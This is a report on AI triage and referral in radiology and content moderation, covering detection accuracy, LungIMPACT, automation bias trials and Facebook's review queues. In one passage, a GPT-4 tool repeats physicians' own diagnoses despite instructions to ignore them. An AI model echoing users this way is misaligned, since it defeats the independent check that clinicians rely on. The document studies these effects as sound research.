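A flag can help only if the software finds the bleed, and products differ greatly in how well they do this. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) ran three products on the same 3,902 head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm, 176 of which showed a bleed. Two of the companies took part only on condition of anonymity.

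| Product | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aidoc | 159 | 17 | 39 |
| Product A | 108 | 68 | 105 |
| Product B | 112 | 64 | 94 |

If a hospital had reordered its list with product A, more than a third of patients with a bleed would have gone to the back of the queue. The true figures may be slightly worse for all three products, because nobody rechecked the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all the software had classified as negative.

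### Why the results differ

Aidoc's software was the most accurate in Stockholm, and AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* reports that Savage and colleagues tested the same software. Poor detection is therefore unlikely to explain their result, and the way the flag was delivered is a more likely reason. Savage and colleagues used a pop-up, which had also failed in Dallas. In Seoul, the probability appeared in the list from which the radiologists picked their next scan, and they evidently followed it.

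The length of the queue matters too, since a flag can't save time on a scan that a radiologist was about to open anyway. Thompson and colleagues put the saving at only a few minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) describes software that upgraded some routine head scans to urgent at Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. Radiologists diagnosed bleeds on the upgraded scans after a median of 19 minutes, compared with 512 minutes on scans that stayed routine.

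AI flagging helps much less with scans that doctors have already marked as urgent. Ginat (2021), in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, found that radiologists opened flagged scans sooner for inpatients and outpatients, but with no significant difference for emergency patients. Imaging Technology News (2023) reports a similar result from a study of blood clots in the lung. Average waits for scans with a clot fell from 33 to 21 minutes, but during regular hours only routine scans benefited. Triage software therefore seems to help most when a patient has an emergency that the referring doctor didn't suspect.

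The result also depends on how common bleeds are. In Savage and colleagues' study, about one scan in five showed a bleed, so flagged scans often waited behind other flagged scans. Thompson and colleagues found that this made little difference in their model. The frequency of bleeds probably has a larger effect on how far radiologists can trust a flag. In Stockholm, where one scan in 22 showed a bleed, 80% of Aidoc's flags and 51% of product A's were correct. With the accuracy measured there, about 96% and 86% of their flags would be correct in a hospital where 22% of scans show a bleed.

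### LungIMPACT: faster reports, same diagnosis date

The bleed studies measured the time until a radiologist opened or reported a scan. Patients benefit only if later steps in their care also happen sooner. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, followed patients past the radiologist's report in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts.

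The trial covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested. Software called qXR, made by Qure.ai, analysed all of them, and whoever wrote the report could always see its findings. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to X-rays it considered abnormal so they could report those first. The trial therefore tested only the change in order, not any effect of AI on accuracy.

| Median time from X-ray to | Usual order | Flagged X-rays first |
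|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The overall time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes scans that patients had months later for unrelated reasons. The row limited to scans within 14 days is more useful because a manual check found that the X-ray had not prompted any of the later scans.

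The 13 hours may also have come partly from making other patients wait longer. Reordering a list can't reduce its average wait, as the ten-scan example shows, yet the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of reporting times all fell. Either a small group of X-rays waited much longer, or staff put off other work to deal with the flags. The trial didn't include X-rays of inpatients and emergency patients, so its results can't show whether those X-rays waited longer.

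### The bottleneck after the report

A suspicious X-ray leads to a CT scan, a clinic appointment and usually further tests, and each has its own queue. Suppose a hospital can give 20 of these patients a CT scan each day and 300 are waiting. A new patient waits 15 days, which is also the typical wait for a chest CT in England. If her X-ray report is ready 13 hours earlier, she joins the CT queue 13 hours earlier but still waits 15 days, because the scanner handles no more patients than before.

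Even if diagnosis had come the full 13 hours sooner, the 46-day wait would have been only about 1% shorter. Woznitza and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a reduction of 10 days. The 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a large benefit is unlikely, but the trial can't rule out a reduction of several days. The result for CT is more precise, with an interval from 7% shorter to 2% longer.

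Faster reporting can help when the next step is also faster. In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the trial included only 49 cancers. In LungIMPACT, only 88 patients had a same-day CT scan on days with reordering and 84 on days without it. English guidelines recommend a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but the hospitals had too few staff and scanners to meet that target routinely.

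Woznitza and colleagues considered requiring a radiologist to review every flagged X-ray before the patient went home, but decided against it because the trial would then have tested a new pathway as well as the software. The trial is therefore a fair test of what happens when a hospital buys triage software and changes nothing else. For *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff at the five sites, who thought that triage worked but that its usefulness depended on the local workload.

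### The 55 cancers that the software did not flag

Doctors diagnosed 558 lung cancers during the trial. Woznitza and colleagues grouped them by whether the software and the person reporting the X-ray had each called it normal or found any abnormality.

| Software | Human report | Cancers | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 22 | 50 days |
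| Abnormal | Normal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

The software classified the X-ray as normal for 55 of the 558 patients, or about 10%. Reordering can't be the main reason the last group waited nearly six months, because it changes reporting times by only hours or days, and half of the X-rays were from days without it. These patients left with a normal result, so nobody had a reason to send them for a CT scan until something else raised suspicion. Some of their tumours may not have been visible on the X-ray.

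The 22 cancers that only a person noticed are the best evidence in the trial for continuing to read unflagged X-rays. If the hospitals had let the software close those cases, as in the Spanish strategy, these patients would probably have waited far longer than 50 days.

The software found something abnormal on the X-rays of another 53 patients whose human report was normal. It looked for 29 kinds of finding and would also count an enlarged heart as abnormal, so radiologists did not necessarily dismiss a correct warning about cancer in every case. Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few definite human errors in this group but have yet to examine it in detail.

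### False alarms and "cry wolf"

Staff who check many false alarms may stop taking the real ones seriously. Woznitza and colleagues call this the "cry wolf" phenomenon. They also warn that a reader worn down by flags may become less alert to abnormalities on X-rays the software has called normal.

In LungIMPACT, staff had plenty of reason to distrust the software. Experts reviewed most of the X-rays on which the software and the human report disagreed about at least one finding. The software had marked an opacity, a pale area that can be a tumour, on 19,215 of these X-rays, and the experts judged 11,284 of those marks (59%) to be wrong. The share would be lower across all X-rays, because the reviewed group excludes those on which software and staff fully agreed. But those 19,215 X-rays alone make up a fifth of all the X-rays in the trial, and only 0.6% of X-rays led to a diagnosis of lung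 cancer.

Staff reported that they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, which limits the extra work but could also make them more likely to dismiss a correct flag. That could explain the 53 cancers with a normal human report, but the trial did not measure trust, and many of those tumours may have been hard for anyone to see. Ignoring some flags is reasonable when most are wrong, but it becomes harmful if staff discount correct flags as heavily as false ones.

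### Rare targets are easier to miss

Triage may also affect how carefully people read the scans left at the back of the list. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches of luggage scans, mammograms and photographs of skin.

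Wolfe, Karla Evans and Robyn Birdwell later slipped 100 test mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal work of a Boston hospital, where cancers are rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that setting, but only 12% when they read the same 100 cases in one sitting. Wolfe warned against treating 30% as the hospital's usual error rate, because the important result is the difference between the two conditions (WBUR, 2011). In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for roughly half of the cancers that screening misses, and that readers can't overcome the effect just by trying harder.

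Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who rarely see a target start to require more evidence before reporting one. Another is that their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested this second explanation on 60 people from the general public (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026). Some laboratory misses are hasty responses that people correct when they have the chance. A radiologist writing a report has more time to catch such a slip than a volunteer pressing a key, so the laboratory figures may overstate the risk in hospitals.

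Sorting a list by risk makes bleeds common at the front and rare at the back. In the Stockholm data, one scan in 22 showed a bleed. If the hospital had sorted its list by Aidoc's flags, four in five flagged scans would have shown a bleed, compared with one in 218 of the rest. A patient whose bleed the software missed would then wait longer, and the scan's reader would have seen almost no bleeds since finishing the flagged scans.

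None of the triage studies tested this directly. In LungIMPACT, human readers reported the X-ray as abnormal for 89% of the cancers where the software had marked it abnormal, and for 40% of those where the software had marked it normal. But tumours that software misses are probably also harder for people to see, and the readers could see the software's findings whether or not it had reordered the list. The Seoul radiologists' success with both missed bleeds is reassuring but involves only two patients.

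The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. A hospital could copy this by giving radiologists occasional sets of old scans with known bleeds before they start on the unflagged list. That would take reading time, and in the experiments the bursts also led people to raise more false alarms.

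## Clinicians who are told that the model is unsure

The break-even calculation, like most evaluations of referral, assumes that reviewers are as accurate on a referred case as they would have been without AI. In these evaluations, researchers take decisions that people made without AI, add a model's predictions for the same cases and calculate how accurate a combination of the two would have been, as Leibig and colleagues did with old mammograms. The people who made those decisions were not told that a model had been too unsure to give an answer.

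In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data.

### Hiding the model's bad predictions

The clinicians assessed written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure (severe shortness of breath). Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them or none. For each patient, the clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose from the matching treatments, which were antibiotics, diuretics and steroids. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to establish the right answers.

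Each clinician assessed three cases without AI and then six with a model's scores for the three conditions. Three of those six included bad predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score, including the bad ones. For the other 134, the words "the model defers to you" replaced the bad scores, while the patient's other scores stayed visible. These clinicians could continue only after confirming that the message meant the model might or might not have predicted the condition.

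The table covers only the conditions with bad predictions.

| | Without AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses correct | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Absent conditions diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment decisions correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

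The diagnosis figures come from the paper's first version, and the treatment figures from a 2026 revision that lowered the estimates of treatment accuracy by two or three points.

Showing clinicians bad predictions cut their accuracy by 10 points for diagnosis and 12 for treatment. Hiding those predictions restored most of the lost accuracy in diagnosis, the main outcome in the preregistered plan. On that measure, the assumption behind the simulations holds up fairly well.

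However, clinicians who saw the message made different kinds of error than they had without AI. They missed 46% of conditions, compared with 39% without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. They also left out 42% of the treatments that patients needed, a statistically significant rise from 31%, and gave just as many unneeded ones. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may harm these patients more than overtreatment.

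### Why the message may have led to missed treatments

When a patient has pneumonia and the model is wrong, its score falls in the "unlikely" range. Clinicians who saw these wrong scores missed 41% of needed treatments, and those who instead saw a message that the model was unsure missed 42%. When the patient did not have the condition, a wrong "likely" score led to more unneeded treatment, but the message did not.

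This pattern fits one of the two explanations that Jabbour and colleagues suggest. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had just confirmed that it didn't mean that. The other explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, and the screen shows a high score for heart failure and the message for pneumonia. Heart failure already explains the breathlessness, so the clinician may not look hard for a second cause.

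Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. Clinicians may learn from experience what a withheld prediction means. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

The order of the cases is another possible cause. Every clinician did the three cases without AI first, and no group continued without it. Random assignment makes the comparison between the message and the bad predictions fair, but the comparison with no AI was not randomized. Clinicians may have prescribed less by the seventh case because they were tired or hurried. They were also filling in an online survey for a $50 gift card, and might take more care with real patients.

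### A referral system that already knew the answers

The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong one, and added enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. This let them study how clinicians react to a referral without poor referrals complicating the results. But no real model can identify all its own errors, and many of the cases it refers are ones it would have got right. Qwen3, for example, was right on about three-quarters of the maths questions it referred.

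The difference matters near the break-even point, where clinicians are about as accurate as the model on the cases it refers. If the hidden predictions are right only 11% of the time, almost any clinician improves on them. But if a model would have been right on 60% of the treatment decisions it referred, clinicians who are right 62% of the time would do slightly better than the model, and clinicians who are right 55% of the time would do worse. A hospital that had measured its clinicians only without AI would then expect referral to help when it actually lowered accuracy. The seven-point drop in treatment accuracy could be due to chance, so it is a reason to measure clinicians on cases that carry the message, rather than evidence that referral fails.

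The message could also lead clinicians to miss more needed treatments and give fewer unneeded ones. Overall accuracy can then stay the same while patients get worse care. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is, so a hospital needs to count missed and unneeded treatments separately.

### Wildlife photographs, where the message helped

In an earlier experiment, Bondi, Koster and colleagues found that people were more accurate when told that a model had referred a case to them (*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, 2022). They recruited 198 people online to decide whether each of 80 photographs referred by a model contained an animal. The photographs came from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which wind or heat often sets off when no animal is there. The task was hard, and the researchers chose photographs on which the model was right exactly half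 the time.

Each participant saw 20 photographs in each of four conditions. The table shows how often they were right. The two approximate figures follow from published averages.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the referral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model had referred the photograph | 61.9% | about 59% |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who knew about the referral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. The researchers could not check this because they did not record how long people took. In the respiratory study, clinicians who saw the message also rated their cases as slightly harder but missed more treatments.

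Showing the prediction lowered accuracy even though the model was right as often as it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, and seeing the prediction on its own raised their accuracy on these by 5.1 points. They were mostly guessing on photographs it got wrong, so they were easier to sway, and their accuracy fell by 8.7 points. A reviewer who finds the same cases hard as the model is most easily swayed when the model is wrong. This is a good reason to hide the model's guess on a referred case, at least until the reviewer has made a decision.

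The two studies differ in ways that could explain why the message had opposite effects. In the photograph study, people answered one question per photograph and the model either gave a prediction or did not, so no other predictions could distract them. The clinicians had three conditions to consider and could see scores for some of them. The photograph study also measured only overall accuracy, which could hide a shift from one kind of error to the other. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their results would carry over to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

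The benefit may also be smaller in a real review queue. In the experiment, the message appeared on half of the photographs, which made them stand out. In a queue of only referred cases, every case could carry the message, so it would give reviewers no reason to concentrate harder on any particular one.

### Wrong advice with no warning

When a model refers a case, the reviewer at least knows to be careful. A confident error comes with no warning, and in workplaces where people see the model's output on every case, their own judgement is the only remaining check. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested that check with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each scan a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious it looks. They believed an AI system was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen them. The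 first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got more than half of the scans wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

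These figures probably exaggerate the harm in ordinary practice. Nobody read the scans without a suggestion, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. Requiring the exact category is also a strict test. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of radiology residents, grouped categories 4 and 5 together because they have similar implications for care, whereas Dratsch and colleagues would count a 4 instead of a 5 as an error. José Daniel Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than a system in clinical use would make and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment is strong evidence that radiologists at every level can be misled, but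 a poor estimate of how often they are.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did include readings without AI. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, artery bulges that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the software had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm.

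The three least experienced readers rated these vessels as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the software and 9 times without it. The three most experienced readers rated the vessels as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. With so few readers, this does not prove that experience protects against false marks, especially as it gave only partial protection in the mammography experiment. But a marked vessel gives the reader something specific to look at again, which a suggested category does not.

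The software also helped the least experienced readers most. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97% and specificity stayed at 79%. Habitually following the software can therefore improve overall results while making some errors more likely, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the software is right.

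### Cancers that the software did not flag

Automation bias can also cause people to miss things. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission (following wrong advice) from errors of omission (failing to act because the system did not prompt them). Omissions matter more for review queues because nothing prompts the reader to check a confident error that was not flagged.

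Sánchez's review describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast screening cases with and without AI marks. Of the cancers that the AI had missed and left unmarked, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it.

This is a 45% drop, the same size as the gap in cancer detection on normal-tagged scans between the two groups in Germany's PRAIM study. The exact match is a coincidence, since both estimates are very imprecise and the British test contained many more AI errors than routine screening would. But the British test compared the same readers on the same cases, which PRAIM did not, so it makes automation bias a more plausible explanation for at least part of the German gap.

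The aneurysm study does not test this danger, because the researchers selected scans for the software's correct findings and false alarms. But many of the people who read the scans assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they were not very worried about aneurysms it might overlook. Some said that having the results encouraged complacency. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, a pressure that is absent when the software marks nothing.

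### Written advice from language models

A language model gives a diagnosis with fluent reasons, which may be harder to check than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in the summer of 2025. They were free to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

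Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 to 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

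The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered accuracy to well below what people achieved unaided. Wrong scores had the same effect in the respiratory study.

However, people may not be especially inclined to trust machines. Sánchez's review cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. It lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Automation bias may therefore be partly an ordinary tendency to accept advice when unsure. A second doctor's opinion could then cause the same problem if it reaches the first doctor too early.

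### Judging before seeing the output

An obvious remedy is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the model's, as German radiologists did when they saw alerts only after a first reading. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. In the trial, 70 US physicians received up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own analysis with the physician's.

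Physicians who answered first averaged 75% before they saw the model's analysis and 82% after. Those who saw the analysis first averaged 85%. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

This result does not show that judging first fails to protect against errors, because the researchers planted none. The model alone scored 87%, so physicians would usually have gained by relying on it more. Still, among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the model, compared with 52 in which scores rose. Testing whether judging first protects against errors would require looking separately at the cases where the model was wrong.

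The trial also found an unexpected problem with letting the physician go first. Physicians pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the chat included them and 3% when it did not. A second opinion that copies the first is of little use for catching errors. The software can easily avoid this by running the model on the case alone and holding back the result until the physician has answered.

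Even with an independent model, people may change a correct first answer because they trust the output more than themselves. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and then gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a category, roughly as many said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement as said it had shown them something they had overlooked. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A reader can thus become more certain because the model's output matches theirs, without looking at the scan again.

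### Showing how reliable each answer is

RSNA quotes Dratsch's suggestion that systems could show users the probability of each output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of a similar idea with language models. The researchers gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, which the researchers averaged.

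Physicians with these warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the amount by which the planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the earlier trial, if the two are comparable. This remedy has the best direct evidence of those tested here, because the trial was randomised and included wrong advice. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the rating for each case produced the gain, since the same physicians saw both.

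The planted errors may also have made the warnings look better than they would be in practice. When a researcher alters ChatGPT's advice, other models are less likely to share the mistake and may easily detect it. They are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own, such as when a case closely resembles a more common disease. All three models might then rate the wrong answer highly. If that answer got a green light, another confident error would go unflagged, and physicians might check it less carefully than they would with no light.

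### Explanations, training and Article 14

Explanations of a model's answer often fail to help clinicians spot bad reasoning, according to Sánchez's review. Many explanation methods produce a plausible account after the model has made its prediction, and different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. An explanation is more likely to help if it points to something the clinician can check, such as a spot on a scan or a test result in the patient's record.

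Training has not been enough either. All 44 physicians in the 2025 trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much the course helped. The course was also general, and clinicians might learn more from practice on cases where the tool they use is wrong, with immediate feedback, but none of these trials tested that.

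Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest.

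A provider could meet the awareness requirement with clear instructions and a warning on the screen. The physicians in Pakistan had considerably more preparation than that, so a hospital can't assume that clinicians who know about automation bias will resist it. It could test whether they do by occasionally giving them old cases with known answers and a wrong or missing flag, and comparing their accuracy with that of colleagues who see the same cases without AI.

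## Content moderation: the Christchurch video and the ranking of review queues

Facebook could not have people review every post, as a hospital with enough staff could do with its scans. In 2023 it had about four million posts a month for each reviewer, and a reviewer who opened one every second, day and night, would see only two-thirds of them. The order of the queue also matters, because people keep viewing and sharing a harmful post while it waits for review.

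### How a post reaches a reviewer

Facebook's software may remove near-certain violations itself and sends less certain ones to people, as King and Gotimer (2020) explain in *How We Review Content*. Other posts stay up, and reviewers are unlikely to see them unless users report them. According to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*, software also matches each post to reviewers who know the subject and the language.

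A user report doesn't depend on the model's score, so it can expose an error the model made with high confidence. But it doesn't guarantee a human decision. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says its software resolves some reports automatically, with or without taking action. This saves a lot of work, because reviewers used to spend most of their time on user reports, many of them about mild or plainly harmless posts. But if the software relies on the same model that missed the post, the report adds little.

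Meta ranks the queue by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Its description gives no formula, but a simple one would multiply the three, as in this invented example.

| Post | Chance of a violation | Views in the next hour | Harm per view | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible threat of violence | 30% | 500 | 20 | 3,000 |
| Scam advert | 90% | 2,000 | 1 | 1,800 |
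| Insult | 60% | 20 | 2 | 24 |

The threat goes first although it is the least likely to break the rules. Posts are selected for the queue based on uncertainty, then ranked by expected harm. If posts keep arriving faster than reviewers can check them, reviewers will never reach the insult. King and Gotimer accept that reviewers will see fewer low-severity reports about posts that aren't spreading widely.

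### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) gave the company's first account, and Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* gave a fuller one the same week.

The broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views while it was live. Facebook's software did not flag it. The first user report came 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, by which time it had about 4,000 views.

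Facebook says nobody reported the video during the broadcast, but Jared Holt, a reporter for Right Wing Watch, says he reported it while it was live, according to Business Insider. If Holt is right, Facebook also lost or overlooked a report that should have gone to the front of the queue under its own rules.

Rosen blames the failure to flag the video on a lack of examples. A classifier needs many thousands of examples of what it is meant to find. Facebook had enough examples of nudity and terrorist propaganda, but very few of footage like the Christchurch video.

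A more sensitive detector would also have flagged more harmless videos. Rosen points out that attack footage looks like streams of video games, and that if software flagged thousands of those, reviewers could miss a real attack. Facebook had millions of live broadcasts a day, and a detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of just two million would give reviewers 2,000 false alarms. The low-prevalence effect suggests that reviewers who saw almost nothing but games would also get worse at recognising an attack.

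### Why the first report had to wait

Facebook reviewed reports about live videos faster because it might still be able to alert the emergency services. In 2018 it had extended this faster review to live videos that had ended within the past few hours, but only if the user reported them for suicide. The first report about the Christchurch video gave a different reason, so it went through another procedure. A fixed rule set the priority, and whoever wrote it had not anticipated this case.

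Rosen does not say how long the report waited, but we can estimate it from police times. The police received their first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29 p.m., according to Good Morning America. If the broadcast was running at the time of that call, the first user report came between 1:53 and 2:10 p.m. In that case, the video stayed up for at least 19 minutes after the report, and perhaps for more than half an hour.

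Faster review could have prevented some of the roughly 3,800 views after the broadcast ended. It might not have stopped the copies, since a user of the forum 8chan had posted a link to one before anyone alerted Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. Its matching software, which compares uploads with known videos, blocked 1.2 million of them before they appeared. The other 300,000 got through, largely because people had filmed their screens, re-cut the footage or altered it on purpose. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

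The company responded to the copies by matching soundtracks as well as images. It also said it was reconsidering which kinds of reports should get accelerated review and exploring whether AI could detect attacks in live video. It rejected a broadcast delay, partly because that would also delay user reports.

The priority rule was the easiest of these to fix because changing it requires no new detection technology. But every category that Facebook adds to the fast queue lengthens the wait for the suicide reports already in it. A better rule also doesn't help if nobody reports a broadcast while it is live.

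The 4,000 views of the Christchurch video would barely have changed Facebook's general measure of missed posts. That measure is prevalence, the concentration of violating material on the site, averaged over billions of views. Facebook (2019) tracks it because it includes posts that nobody detected or reported, which makes it a kind of audit of unflagged cases.

### Three decisions that affect each other

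Lykouris and Weng put the flag, the queue and the reviewers into one mathematical model. When a post arrives, the platform decides whether to leave it up for now (classification) and whether to send it to reviewers (admission). When a reviewer is free, the platform picks the next post (scheduling). Each admitted post delays others, and each review provides a label that helps the software classify similar posts later, so a rule that makes one of these decisions well can still harm the other two.

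In the model, the software can detect a post's type, such as a text with a certain word in it, but not whether that particular post is harmful. There is a loss for every hour that a harmful post stays up or a good post is missing. The losses stop at the end of the post's lifetime, when people no longer view it.

For each type of post, let r be the average hourly loss per post if nobody reviews it and the platform makes the better choice between keeping and removing all posts of that type. If half the posts do one unit of harm an hour and the other half do one unit of good, r is 0.5 with either choice. If 95% are harmful, the platform removes them all and r is 0.05.

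This measure can prioritise different posts from the usual two thresholds, which send posts to review when their average harm is close to zero. Suppose that 95% of posts of one type do 2 units of good an hour and 5% do 18 units of harm. The average post does one unit of good, so a system with two thresholds might leave them all up unreviewed, even though r is 0.9. Now suppose that every post of another type does 0.1 units of harm. The average is close to zero, but review gains nothing because removing the post is always right.

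Lykouris and Weng call their algorithm BACID. In its basic form, it works as follows.

1. Leave the post up if its type does more good than harm on average. Otherwise remove it.
2. Multiply r by the post's lifetime to get the expected loss without a review.
3. Count the posts of the same type already waiting, Q, and send the new post to reviewers if β × r × lifetime is at least Q. The multiplier β is one divided by the square root of the number of types times the longest lifetime.
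4. When a reviewer is free, multiply each type's Q by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. Take the oldest post from the type with the highest result.
5. If the reviewer disagrees with the first decision, reverse it.

Suppose there are two types of post, both with a lifetime of 100 hours, so that β is about 0.07. In the first type, half the posts are harmful, so the expected loss is 50 and step 3 compares 3.5 with Q. The system admits a new post of this type if no more than three are waiting. In the second type, 95% of the posts are harmful, so step 3 compares 0.35 with Q and the system admits a post only when none is waiting. Reviewers therefore check some nearly certain decisions at quiet times and hardly any at busy ones.

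BACID takes harm into account when deciding whether to admit a post for review, and then mostly works on the longest queue. Meta's system uses harm to set the order in which posts are reviewed. Order matters less when the queue is short, because every admitted post is reviewed fairly soon.

### What the algorithm guarantees

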